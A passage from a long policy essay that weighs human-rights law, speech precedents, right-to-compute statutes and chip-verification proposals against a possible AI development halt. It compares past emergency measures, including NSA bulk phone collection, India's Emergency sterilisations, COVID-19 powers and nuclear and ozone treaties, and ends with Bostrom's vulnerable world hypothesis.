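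No emergency allows a state to suspend the right to life, the ban on torture, freedom of thought or the rule against retroactive punishment. So a court could never convict a scientist for publishing a paper when doing so was lawful. The ICCPR doesn't list the right to a fair trial among these protections, but the Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the treaty, says the right's fundamental requirements still apply in an emergency. The Atlas of Torture, an online legal database, summarises the Committee's position.

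The Siracusa Principles allow states to derogate from rights only in response to an "actual or imminent" danger, and rule out measures taken "merely because of an apprehension of potential danger". Read literally, this wording would bar derogations based on an AI catastrophe that experts think might happen in the 2030s.

The European Court of Human Rights has given governments more discretion. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Britain suspended part of the right to liberty so that it could detain foreign terrorism suspects without charge when it could not deport them. Most of the men who challenged this spent years in high-security detention. In 2009 the court accepted, in *Case of A. and Others v. the United Kingdom*, that there had been an emergency, although al-Qaeda had not yet attacked Britain when the government derogated and no other member state had done the same. The judges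 thought national authorities were better placed than an international court to assess the danger, and added that a state need not wait for disaster before acting.

An AI catastrophe would easily be severe enough to threaten the life of the nation. One British judge, Lord Hoffmann, denied that terrorism did so, because in his view the danger had to be to the institutions of government or the existence of the community. Human extinction would meet even that standard.

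A government would find it harder to show that the threat from AI is imminent. The European judges accepted that an attack was imminent because one might come without warning at any time, and supporters of a halt could say the same of a training run that produces an uncontrollable system. They could add that if nobody can recover the model's weights once they have spread, governments may have to act long before the harm occurs. But the British government had evidence of planned attacks by a group that had just killed thousands of people, and the British courts examined that evidence, including the secret part. A government derogating because of AI would have to rely largely on forecasts about systems that do not yet exist. Its claim would probably fail under the Siracusa wording and would be arguable in Strasbourg. Evidence that a particular system was close to escaping control would make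 the claim much stronger.

The Human Rights Committee also expects derogations to be exceptional and temporary, which doesn't suit a halt that might last for decades. The European court has not explicitly required this, and it has accepted emergencies in Northern Ireland that lasted for many years. In the British terrorism case, it noted that Parliament reviewed the powers every year. Under the draft halt, the governments themselves would carry out a review every three years.

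Britain eventually lost the case. The judges found the measure discriminatory and disproportionate because it let the government detain only foreigners, although citizens also posed the threat. Emergency powers that applied only to foreign-born AI researchers would be open to the same challenge.

Chip controls, however, may be lawful without a public emergency. The rights to privacy, expression and movement already allow ordinary limits, and under the Siracusa Principles a state may not derogate from them if those limits would be enough. Derogation matters for harsher measures, such as detention without charge. A critic could therefore challenge those measures by showing that AI is not yet an emergency, but that argument would not rule out a chip register.

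### The duty to protect life

Supporters of strong controls can appeal to human rights too. Article 6 of the ICCPR protects the right to life, and the Human Rights Committee said in General Comment 36 (2018) that states must therefore take reasonable steps against reasonably foreseeable threats to life, including threats from private companies. A state can breach this duty even if nobody has died. The committee also wants states to take all necessary measures to stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction, which matters if AI could help people build them.

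The climate case *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz v. Switzerland* (2024) shows that a court can require states to act against a slow, global danger. An association of more than 2,000 older Swiss women complained that their government's inadequate action on climate change exposed them to dangerous heatwaves. The European Court of Human Rights ruled that the right to respect for private and family life includes effective protection from the serious effects of climate change. Switzerland had failed in its duty to provide this protection, partly because it had not worked out a national limit on its remaining emissions. The court gave states little freedom to decide whether to fight climate change but a lot of freedom to choose how.

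The Swiss ruling does not transfer easily to AI. The court relied on decades of measurements and on the reports of a scientific panel that governments had endorsed. On AI, even pioneers such as Hinton and LeCun disagree widely about the danger. Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with both men, argues in *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023) that this disagreement shows great uncertainty, which at such high stakes is reason enough for much more research into the risks. This is a modest demand from someone who is worried about extinction.

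A state still has some duties when the science is disputed. In *Tătar v. Romania* (2009), a case about a gold mine that used cyanide, the European court referred to the principle that a lack of scientific certainty does not justify delaying proportionate measures against serious and irreversible damage. But cyanide was a known poison, and the mine had already had an accident. A court might well rule that a government must investigate the danger from AI and make companies test and report on their systems. It is much less likely to order a halt, because General Comment 36 excludes measures that put a disproportionate burden on the state.

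The Strasbourg judges also rejected the argument that one country's emissions are too small to matter. This reasoning applies less well to a national AI ban, because every tonne of carbon Switzerland saves reduces warming a little whatever other countries do, whereas a country that stops developing AI alone may only change who builds the dangerous system. The duty to protect life is therefore a stronger argument for negotiating an agreement than for stopping alone. Any measure a government takes to meet this duty must still pass the proportionality test.

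### Nuclear secrets and publishable code

American law has one well-known case of a court stopping a publication because it might contribute to mass death. In 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to print an article by Howard Morland explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland, who had no access to classified documents, had pieced the design together from public sources and interviews. The government sued under the "born secret" rule of the Atomic Energy Act.

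Judge Robert Warren ordered the magazine not to publish the technical parts. He accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, but thought it might help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb sooner. If he wrongly allowed publication and nuclear war followed, he wrote, "our right to life is extinguished and the right to publish becomes moot." His reasoning is very close to the case for a ban on AI research, in which a small contribution to an irreversible disaster outweighs a serious but recoverable loss of freedom.

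*United States v. Progressive* is a weak precedent, though. While the appeal was pending, a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter containing much of the same information. The government dropped the case, so no higher court ruled on it, and the magazine published the article about six months after the judge's order. The order did not keep the information secret, which is a problem for any publication ban at the suitability step.

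Warren restrained specific passages about an existing weapon whose effects nobody doubted, whereas a ban on AI algorithms would concern systems that may never be built and a field with many peaceful uses. Nuclear secrecy also worked partly because a bomb needs rare materials that governments can guard. Chips are the nearest equivalent in AI, but algorithmic advances are often valuable because they reduce the number of chips needed.

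Computer code got more protection in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics, had written an encryption program and wanted to publish it. US export rules treated strong encryption as a weapon and required a licence to put the code on the internet. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one. It held that programmers use source code to express ideas to one another and that the licensing scheme was a prior restraint, which means a requirement to get official permission before speaking. Officials had almost unlimited discretion and no firm deadline, and their decisions were not subject to review by a court.

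This ruling isn't binding either, because the full appeals court withdrew it to rehear the case. The government loosened the rules before the rehearing took place. But in 2000 another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code, and that judgment stands.

American law would probably make it easier to restrict the release of a dangerous AI model than the discussion of how to make one, although a lasting halt requires restricting both. A paper that describes a better training method is ordinary scientific speech. Source code comes close, because people write it and read it. Model weights are much less certain to be protected as speech, because nobody can read them as an argument. The *Bernstein* panel itself stressed that it was not calling all software expressive.

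### Right-to-compute laws

Some American legislators want to protect computing itself. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) was the first state law of this kind. It treats owning and using computing tools as part of the rights to property and free expression. Any government restriction on a lawful use that infringes those rights must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest".

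American lawyers call this test strict scrutiny, and NetChoice, a technology industry group, praises a similar bill in those terms in *New Hampshire HB 1124, The Right to Compute Act* (2026). The Montana version includes the necessity step twice, because it defines a compelling interest as one of the highest order that the government cannot achieve by less restrictive means. Preventing human extinction would surely be important enough, so a dispute would be about how narrow the measure was.

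The act covers hardware, software and algorithms, but its legal force is limited. It binds only the state and its local governments and leaves federal law unchanged, so it could not block an act of Congress or a treaty. It is also an ordinary statute, which a later legislature can repeal. And because it protects "lawful purposes", a state that banned a certain kind of training could argue that such training was no longer lawful and that the act did not apply.

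The act's origins bear on how far it reflects a wider consensus. Pluribus News' *Montana emerges as tech policy leader* traces it to the Frontier Institute, a free-market think tank whose board includes the bill's sponsor. Gizmodo's *Right to Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US*, a critical report, found similar bills in New Hampshire, Ohio and South Dakota, and one in Idaho that had failed in committee. ALEC Action's *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute*, from a conservative group that promotes model laws, argued for the New Hampshire bill, which would have made the state the second to adopt such a law. Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)*, a bill tracker, records that the bill went to interim study and did not become law.

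Many voters and local governments, by contrast, increasingly support limits on data centres, for reasons that have little to do with extinction. In September 2026 California adopted seven laws on data centres, three of which require disclosure of water and other resource use, according to CalMatters' *Newsom Clamps Down on California Data Centers* (2026). Hundreds of American cities have banned data centres or reversed approvals. On its campaign page *Tell Governor Hochul to Sign These Bills*, the New York branch of the ACLU, a leading civil liberties organisation, asks the governor to approve a moratorium on data centre growth. Civil libertarians evidently do not regard every limit on computing as a violation of rights.

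### Three controls put through the test

**A register of large chip clusters** passes most of the steps. A law can state clearly how many chips trigger the duty to register. The register would help as long as the most capable models need large clusters. Most owners would be companies, which have weaker privacy interests than people in their homes. California's disclosure laws suggest that governments already treat reporting by data centres as ordinary regulation.

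The register is most open to challenge at the necessity step, once officials want to know what the chips are doing as well as where they are. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) compares verification methods, which differ a lot in what they reveal.

| Method | What inspectors learn | Readiness in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Visits and security cameras | How many chips are on the site and whether any leave | Usable at once |
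| A device that reports a chip's location | Possibly only the general area | Needs better protection against tampering |
| Repeating part of the owner's declared work | Details of code and data, unless a trusted facility keeps them secret | Needs computing facilities that both sides trust |
| Limiting the data that can flow between groups of chips | Little about the work, and no code | Probably possible with small changes to existing technology |

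Inspections can intrude on the privacy of people who own no chips. A data centre may rent its machines to hospitals, newspapers or political parties, and inspectors who looked at its work might see those customers' data. An owner could argue that cameras and access to code go too far if a location device or a limit on data flow would be enough. The government would reply that a method counts as an alternative only if it works, and Scher and Thiergart thought that most of the methods they studied still needed years of development. They also warned that a state trying to cheat could spread a training run over many sites, so inspectors might have to monitor fairly small data centres. Including smaller data centres would affect more people and make the intrusion harder to defend as proportionate.

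*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more ambitious solution, which is to seal each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that checks what the chip does. The processor could confirm that a training run stayed below a limit without revealing the run's exact size or any other technical detail. If engineers can build this, sending inspectors to look at people's code will become harder to justify.

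But the same device could refuse to run a computation without a valid licence, or block a chip whose owner missed a compulsory software update, which might be due every three months. Petrie and colleagues describe these rules as optional and want the design to be open to public inspection. The device would still reduce one intrusion by making another kind of control much easier, which a judge who considered only privacy would miss.

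**Monitoring named researchers** is also hard to justify at the necessity step, but for a different reason. Under the *Zakharov* rules, officials need facts that point to the particular person, and knowing how to train a large model isn't such a fact. However, the European court allows surveillance of someone who isn't a suspect but may have information about an offence, if the law makes clear who falls into that group.

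A government could avoid part of the difficulty by making the forbidden research a crime. Reasonable suspicion of that crime could then justify surveillance of a particular researcher, but the surveillance would be lawful only if the ban was. Calling the programme bulk surveillance would not help much, because the *Big Brother Watch* judgment requires extra authorisation for search terms linked to identifiable people, and every name on a list of scientists is such a term. Voluntary interviews and protection for whistleblowers, which Scher and Thiergart expect to be effective, would be much easier to defend.

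**A criminal ban on publishing algorithms** is most vulnerable at the first step of the legal test, which requires that people be able to tell in advance what they may not publish, especially when they could go to prison for it. The draft halt covers methods that would significantly increase capabilities towards superintelligence, and a scientist may not know whether a method does that until others have tried it at scale. If the officials who decide which methods are banned also keep their tests secret, she can't learn from their past decisions either.

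Listing the forbidden methods would make the ban more precise, but a public list would reveal which methods work. A ban on the whole subject, such as any technique that makes general AI cheaper to train, would be clear enough but would cover much of ordinary machine learning, so it would probably fail at the necessity step.

A government could instead require researchers to submit certain papers for review before publication. The review would need narrow criteria, a short deadline and a quick appeal to a court to avoid the faults the judges found in *Bernstein*. It would be less restrictive than a blanket criminal ban, but the court would need to see the technical evidence, and the author would need to know enough of it to respond. For the most dangerous discoveries, the government might be unwilling to show the evidence to either.

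## What past emergency measures cost and achieved

Governments have often limited rights to avert a disaster they feared, and some of those episodes left good records of what harm the limits did and whether they worked. The results were more mixed than critics expect. New Humanist's essay on AI describes the pattern these critics have in mind, in which frightened democracies adopt emergency powers and the damage outlasts the fear. The essay also likens some AI campaigners to the leaders of a moral panic, who push legislators into rushed laws that are hard to undo: "Panics fade, but laws linger." The comparison doesn't show that the campaigners' fears are mistaken.

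### Telephone records after September 2001

After the attacks of September 2001, American officials feared further attacks by people already in the country. That October the National Security Agency (NSA) began collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. It did so at first on the president's authority, and from 2006 under secret court orders based on Section 215 of the Patriot Act. The records showed who had called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. The public learned of the programme in June 2013, when the contractor Edward Snowden leaked one of the orders.

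NSA analysts could look up a phone number only if they reasonably suspected a link to terrorism, but each search returned the number's contacts, their contacts, and those people's contacts. If everyone has 75 contacts, one search reaches 75 × 75 × 75, or about 420,000 numbers. The NSA started from about 300 numbers in 2012, so at that rate its searches would have covered more than 120 million numbers if none overlapped.

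The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent executive-branch agency, examined the programme's results with access to classified files. Its chairman told Congress that the board's task was to balance counterterrorism with privacy and civil liberties (Medine, 2014, *Statement of David Medine*). In January 2014 the board reported that it could not find "a single instance" in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States. In seven years the programme had arguably identified one unknown suspect. He had sent money to a Somali militant group but was not planning an attack, and the board thought the FBI might have found him without the programme.

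Two of the board's five members dissented, according to Free Government Information. One of them, Rachel Brand, objected that a programme's worth can't depend only on whether it has already stopped an attack. She had a point, because a safeguard against rare disasters may go unused for years. But the programme's successor did little better. Under a 2015 law, the phone companies kept the records and the NSA requested what it needed. The board later found that the successor had cost about $100 million in four years and led to one significant investigation.

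In July 2014 the same board judged that another NSA programme, which targeted particular foreigners abroad, had been valuable. It credited that programme with uncovering previously unknown terrorists or plots in about thirty cases. The earlier findings therefore don't show that surveillance in general is useless.

The phone programme also shows how little an expiry date can achieve. Congress kept extending Section 215's expiry date, and judges renewed the roughly 90-day court orders more than thirty times. Most of the public didn't know what Congress was renewing, the judges heard only the government's side, and the court didn't fully explain the programme's legal basis in writing until after the leak. The board's public verdict was slow to have an effect, and a year later its recommendation to end bulk collection was still "not implemented", according to Common Dreams (2015). Bulk collection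 stopped in November 2015, fourteen years after it began.

### What readers avoided after the Snowden disclosures

Few Americans could point to any harm the phone programme had done them personally. Critics worried more about a chilling effect, which courts found hard to assess. A few months before Snowden's disclosures, the US Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to NSA surveillance, partly because it considered the claimed harm too speculative.

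Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, tried to measure the effect by counting visits to Wikipedia. He took 48 English-language articles that matched terrorism-related keywords the Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media, such as "dirty bomb" and "car bomb". He then added up their monthly views from January 2012 to August 2014, more than 81 million in all, and fitted an equation of this form:

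views = *a* + *b* × (month) + *c* × (1 from June 2013, 0 before) + *d* × (months since June 2013)

Here *a* is the starting level and *b* is the existing monthly trend. The chilling effect should appear as a sudden drop, *c*, and possibly as a change in the trend afterwards, *d*.

Monthly views immediately fell by about 995,000, over 30% of the May 2013 figure. Two wars in Gaza had sent huge numbers of readers to the article on Hamas, so Penney also ran the analysis without it. The drop was then just under 25%, and views, which had been rising by about 41,000 a month before the drop, fell by about 26,000 a month after it. English Wikipedia as a whole lost about 15% of its views at the same time, so the general decline can't explain roughly 10 percentage points of the drop.

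He also compared the 30 most privacy-sensitive articles with 23 articles on domestic security, which readers had less reason to avoid. Views of the sensitive articles fell by about 26%, and views of the security articles by about 19%. He calls the second drop statistically insignificant, but he reports a p-value of 0.010 for it, which most researchers would count as significant. When he corrected for the fact that each month's figures tend to resemble the last, the drops became 25% and 7%, and the 7% drop was no longer significant. Views of a third group, on infrastructure, barely changed. The immediate chilling effect looks real, but its estimated size depends a good deal on the method.

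The evidence for a lasting chill is weaker. With the Hamas article included, the trend after June 2013 did not differ significantly from the trend before it, and the data stop fourteen months after the disclosures. Penney acknowledges that he had no true control group, couldn't tell which countries the readers were in and couldn't know whether they found the same information elsewhere. He also asked 415 people how likely they would be to avoid each topic if the government were watching. Their average answer was 2.62, below the midpoint of the 1-to-5 scale.

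Nobody had gone to prison for reading Wikipedia, and there had been no new law or threat. Readers apparently gave up lawful reading because they had learned that the government might be watching. The surveillance was already years old by then, so the chilling effect came from the publicity.

### The fear of overpopulation and India's Emergency

In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich opened *The Population Bomb* by predicting that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s whatever anyone did. Many officials and aid agencies shared the fear, and India was their leading example. The country had come close to famine in the mid-1960s, and President Johnson had used American food shipments to press its government for stronger family planning.

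Indira Gandhi's government declared a state of emergency in June 1975, after a court found her guilty of electoral malpractice and the opposition called for her to resign. The stated reason was internal disturbance, not population growth. The government censored the press, jailed about 110,000 people without trial and persuaded the Supreme Court that detainees had no right to challenge their detention. These measures left little to restrain the sterilisation campaign that her son Sanjay promoted from 1976.

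Officials received sterilisation quotas and pressured others to help meet them. Some states withheld pay from teachers who failed to bring in enough people, and local authorities required a sterilisation certificate for housing, licences or ration cards. In some places the police rounded men up. Doctors carried out more than eight million sterilisations, most of them on men, in the year to March 1977. This was about three times as many as the year before and nearly double the national target. A later commission of inquiry under Justice J. C. Shah recorded 1,774 deaths connected with the operations and more than 500 complaints that officials had sterilised unmarried people.

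The campaign had little lasting effect. India's birth rate fell from about 35 per thousand people in 1975 to 33 in 1977, then stayed at 33 or 34 until the mid-1980s. Voters voted the government out in March 1977, and sterilisations fell below one million in the following year. Fertility eventually fell to about two children per woman, but the decline took four decades and happened mostly without force.

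The predicted famine didn't come either. India's wheat harvest had already more than doubled between the mid-1960s and the early 1970s, before the Emergency began, which weakens any claim that the campaign prevented a famine. Ehrlich had wrongly assumed that farming could not improve fast enough, and officials who accepted his forecast had no reason to wait and see whether it would.

### COVID-19 powers

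During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments used emergency powers against a real danger. In March 2020, researchers at Imperial College London projected about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States if nobody did anything to slow the virus. Over a million Americans died of COVID-19 even with restrictions and, later, vaccines, so the projection was not wildly off.

In *Pandemic backsliding* (2021), Edgell, Lachapelle and colleagues worked with the V-Dem Institute, which measures democracy around the world, to examine how 144 governments behaved between March and December 2020. They counted a measure as a violation only if it clearly went beyond what human rights law allows in an emergency, for instance because it was discriminatory or had no end date. They did not treat lockdowns, school closures or postponed elections as violations in themselves.

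| Violation | Countries, out of 144 |
|---|---|
| Major restrictions on the media | 90 |
| Emergency measures with no time limit | 51 |
| Official disinformation about the virus | 39 |
| Severe limits on the legislature | 29 |
| Discriminatory measures | 24 |
| Breach of rights that no emergency can suspend | 11 |
| Widespread police or military abuse | 6 |

Only 14 countries had no violations. Autocracies committed more violations than democracies, but the two groups overlapped considerably. The media figure probably overstates the effect of the pandemic, because the researchers often couldn't separate new restrictions from those already in force.

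Edgell and colleagues then combined the seven types of violation into an index from 0 to 1 and compared it with reported deaths, allowing for age, health spending and other differences between countries. They found no overall relationship. This weakens governments' claims that they had to break the rules to save lives, but the estimate is too imprecise to show that the violations made no difference. Compared with a country that had no violations, one with the average score of 0.20 could have had anything from about a quarter fewer deaths to a sixth more. The estimated relationship was also positive in some parts of the year and negative in others.

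Reported deaths are a poor measure in countries that censor the news. Countries that restricted the media tended to report fewer deaths, and Edgell and colleagues suspect that these governments were hiding some. *Democratic quality and excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic* avoids much of this problem by counting deaths above the normal level, and it finds that more democratic countries tended to have fewer of them.

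The index covers abuses that came with lockdowns but had no plausible role in stopping the virus, such as jailing journalists. It left out ordinary lockdowns, so these findings don't show whether lockdowns worked.

The abuses also tended to recede. *Pandemic Backsliding*, a policy brief from the same institute by Kolvani, Lundstedt and colleagues (2021), found that most violations came early in the pandemic. By the second quarter of 2021, 83 states had no violations or only minor ones, up from 48 a year earlier, according to *COVID‐19 and democratic resilience*. In many democracies, courts and parliaments had made governments weaken their emergency measures. *Democratic health in the corona pandemic* counts 80 elections postponed in the first two years and about twice as many held on schedule.

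Countries whose democracies were already in trouble did worse. *COVID-19 and democracy*, a review of the research, cites studies arguing that the pandemic sped up the growth of executive power in Hungary, India and El Salvador, and another finding less backsliding where the rule of law was stronger. *Derogations, Democratic Backsliding, and International Human Rights During the COVID-19 Pandemic* finds that states which formally notified the United Nations that they were suspending rights tended to commit fewer abuses, but that this did not reliably hold for states already sliding away from democracy.

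### How often governments misuse emergency powers

Governments commonly declare states of emergency. Bjørnskov and Voigt count at least 137 countries that did so between 1985 and 2014. Misuse is less common but not rare. Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022), in *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, classed 115 of 853 declarations as unlawful, or about 13%. The full rate of misuse is at least that high, because a government can also declare an emergency lawfully and then abuse it.

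Unlawful declarations were more common under autocracies, and more common after political turmoil than after natural disasters. Bjørnskov and colleagues also found more of them in countries whose constitutions list many grounds for an emergency. Perhaps a long list encourages governments to risk an unlawful declaration, even though it gives them more lawful grounds for one. Violations were also more common where a second chamber of parliament had to approve the declaration, which may only mean that a stricter rule is easier to break.

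Bjørnskov and Voigt (2022), in *Emergencies*, studied whether emergency powers help after natural disasters. About nine in ten constitutions contain such powers, which are meant to let governments act quickly. Yet the more advantages a constitution gave the executive, the more people died in a disaster of a given severity. They think the most plausible explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power. Basic rights also suffered more where an emergency was easier to declare.

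The result is a correlation, and countries that give their leaders strong emergency powers may differ in other ways that make disasters deadlier, such as having weak local government. It still casts doubt on the assumption that concentrating power saves lives. It is also more relevant to AI than most single cases because nobody chose the countries for their bad outcomes.

### Controls that cost little liberty

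Governments have also restricted dangerous things for decades without much effect on most people's freedom.

**Nuclear safeguards.** In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Inspectors check these declarations against what they find, seal containers, install cameras and take dust samples that can reveal undeclared work. The inspections cover more than 1,300 sites and cost roughly €150 million a year. The people they monitor are mostly employees of nuclear plants.

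Inspectors missed Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme before 1991, and states responded by giving them wider access. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a bomb in 2006. Some countries on Kennedy's list of potential nuclear powers would probably not have built a bomb anyway, because they had allies to protect them or didn't want one. The safeguards deserve part of the credit for limiting the spread of nuclear weapons, but nobody can say how much.

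The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, and by July 2023 inspectors had confirmed the destruction of every declared stockpile, about 72,000 tonnes in total. Before the pandemic, they also visited about 240 industrial sites a year, under rules that let companies protect trade secrets. The convention did not stop Syria from using sarin after joining, or Russian agents from using a nerve agent in England in 2018.

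American prosecutors charged Carol Anne Bond under the law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention after she smeared irritant chemicals on a romantic rival's mailbox and door. The rival suffered a minor burn on her thumb, and Bond received six years in prison. Prosecutors had applied a law against weapons of mass destruction to a domestic quarrel, and an independent court, the Supreme Court, corrected this by throwing out the conviction in 2014.

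**The Montreal Protocol.** Chemists warned in 1974 that the gases used in spray cans and refrigerators (CFCs) could destroy the ozone layer, and in 1985 British scientists reported a hole over Antarctica. Governments agreed to cut CFC production in the 1987 Montreal Protocol, before researchers had fully settled what caused the hole. Every country has since joined, and production of the controlled substances has fallen by about 99%. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimates that the treaty will prevent more than two million deaths from skin cancer among Americans born before 2100. The costs to individuals were mostly small, such as more expensive inhalers for some people with asthma. When someone secretly resumed production in the 2010s, scientists detected the gas in the atmosphere and traced much of it to eastern China without having to monitor anyone's communications.

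### What separates the two groups

| Case | What the control restricted | Independent review | Expiry date | Evidence of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US phone records | The privacy of nearly all callers | A secret court that heard one side | Yes, but often renewed | A recent attack |
| Indian sterilisation | People's bodies | Almost none | None fixed | A forecast |
| COVID-19 powers | Movement, assembly and often speech | Strong in some countries, absent in others | Missing in 51 countries | Deaths already occurring |
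| Nuclear safeguards | Uranium, plutonium and the plants that handle them | International inspectors | None | Two destroyed cities |
| Chemical inspections | Listed chemicals and factories | International inspectors | None | Use in several wars |
| Montreal Protocol | Listed gases | Trade records and measurements of the air | None | Measured ozone loss, with the cause partly in dispute |

Past emergency measures differ most clearly in whether they controlled materials or people. Tracking uranium does not in itself invade anyone's privacy, and a factory that handles it can follow rules that would be intolerable in a home. The material also has to be scarce or easy to recognise, because otherwise finding it means searching people.

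Independent review also seems to matter. It ended the phone programme, though slowly, and limited the misuse of COVID-19 powers where courts and parliaments were strong. India had almost no independent review until voters could judge the government at an election.

All three of the less harmful regimes are permanent, while the phone programme was kept going by a series of short renewals, so a time limit did not go with less harm in these cases. New Humanist criticises the EU's AI Act for having periodic reviews but no firm expiry date. An expiry date forces a decision, which is useful when the people deciding know how the measure has worked, but most of those deciding on the phone programme didn't. Expiry dates are probably more important for powers over people, since the COVID-19 measures with no time limit could easily have outlasted the virus.

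Governments can overreach even when the evidence of harm is good, as they did in response to terrorism and COVID-19. Evidence is more useful for adjusting a measure later. Ozone can be measured every year, so governments could tighten the Montreal Protocol as they learned more and can now watch the ozone layer recover. India's sterilization campaign had no comparable test. Officials measured success by the number of operations, and the absence of a famine did not show that the threat had passed, since one could still be a year or two away.

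### How far this applies to AI

These cases are all famous, so they are limited evidence about the average measure. Critics remember India and the NSA because those programmes went badly, and supporters of arms control remember the Montreal Protocol because it went well. The study of 853 emergencies is better evidence of how often governments break the rules, but most of those emergencies were short and national. No government has enforced a worldwide halt to a general-purpose technology, so any estimate of the harm a halt would do has to rely on imperfect comparisons.

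A simple list of past measures will also tend to show their harms more clearly than their benefits, because success is harder to see than failure. Families knew when they had lost someone after a botched sterilisation, but nobody can name a person who is alive because a country did not build a bomb. This somewhat strengthens the case for AI controls, but it does not excuse a measure like the phone programme, whose results an independent board checked.

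The chip controls in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty are mostly like nuclear safeguards, because they apply to scarce hardware. But chips are useful for almost anything, so inspecting them would intrude on many more people than inspecting plutonium, which few people need.

The research restrictions look much more like the first group, because they apply to people and what they may say, and they have no end date. The Wikipedia readers Penney studied cut back on lawful reading when the only threat was that somebody might be watching. AI researchers would face known monitoring and possible prison, so many would probably stay well away from anything that might be forbidden. We can only guess how many, because Penney studied casual readers, not scientists whose careers depend on the subject.

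The controls on nuclear weapons, CFCs and chemical weapons were also easier to accept than a halt would be, because they required little sacrifice. The Non-Proliferation Treaty promised its members access to civilian nuclear power, industry found replacements for CFCs, and most armies had concluded that chemical weapons weren't worth having. A halt would withhold the most capable AI systems from companies and governments that badly want them and would have no adequate substitute. The temptation to cheat would be stronger than it was with CFCs, so preventing it would take more policing.

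## Worldwide surveillance and the danger of permanent tyranny

None of the controls in those cases reached everybody on Earth. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom considered whether humanity might one day need one that did. His case for watching everyone fits today's AI poorly, and he claims less than critics of AI controls would imply by citing the paper as a warning of where fear of extinction leads.

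### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put one back. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones bring both benefits and harms. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not yet drawn a black ball, and he thinks this is due to luck rather than careful policy.

His main example starts in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. He imagines that anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Szilard could have begged his colleagues not to publish, but to persuade them he would have had to explain why, which would have spread the secret. If the US government had banned nuclear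 physics, the dismissed physicists would have wondered what the danger was and some would have worked it out, while scientists abroad would have discovered the method anyway.

After a few cities were destroyed, governments might confiscate glass and batteries, raid homes, pay informants and execute people on the spot for keeping forbidden materials. Bostrom calls this the optimistic version. In the pessimistic version, law and order collapses and factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons.

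The vulnerable world hypothesis says that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". Bostrom defines that condition by three features:

- States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes.
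- No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. He calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

Devastation here means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. Bostrom sets the threshold there because he thinks even people who distrust government surveillance would accept much more of it to prevent destruction on that scale.

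He describes four ways in which a technology could make the world vulnerable.

| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example | What might contain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that a few malicious people can cause it | Bombs made from glass, metal and a battery | Policing that stops almost every attempt, in every country |
| 2a | Powerful actors gain from doing something that could devastate civilisation | A nuclear balance that rewards whoever strikes first | Global governance |
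| 2b | Very many people gain from slightly harmful acts that add up | Much more severe global warming | Rules that bind every state, sometimes backed by surveillance |
| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger that even well-coordinated people miss | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | More caution, unless someone less cautious follows |

Bostrom's "high-tech panopticon" is meant for Type 1 vulnerabilities. In this scheme, everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that record continuously. AI software examines the recordings and passes anything suspicious to a human officer, who can question the wearer or send police or a drone. The system blurs intimate body parts, and other people and programs monitor the officers for abuse. Bostrom chose the Orwellian name "freedom tag" as a reminder of how governments could use such a system.

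Assuming the cost falls to about $140 per person per year, Bostrom calculates that monitoring everyone would take less than 1% of world output. For 7.7 billion people, that comes to about $1.1 trillion a year, slightly more than 1% of world output in 2019 at market exchange rates and less than 1% after adjusting for lower prices in poor countries. Either way, money would not be much of an obstacle. Bostrom thinks the system might even save money by reducing crime, though his calculation does not account for any loss of liberty.

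### What Bostrom does and doesn't claim

Bostrom calls it an open question whether the world is vulnerable, although he thinks it would be unreasonable to feel at all confident that it isn't. He says the hypothesis provides a "pro tanto" reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, meaning one that other reasons may outweigh, but he doesn't recommend the panopticon.

The strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true, so someone who gives the hypothesis a 5% chance should give the reason about a tenth of the weight that someone who gives it 50% does. Bostrom leaves the weighing to others and says little about the drawbacks, because he thinks they are already well known. He does name the worst, which is that a world government captured by a harmful ideology or interest group might never allow the experiments that would show people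 a better way to live.

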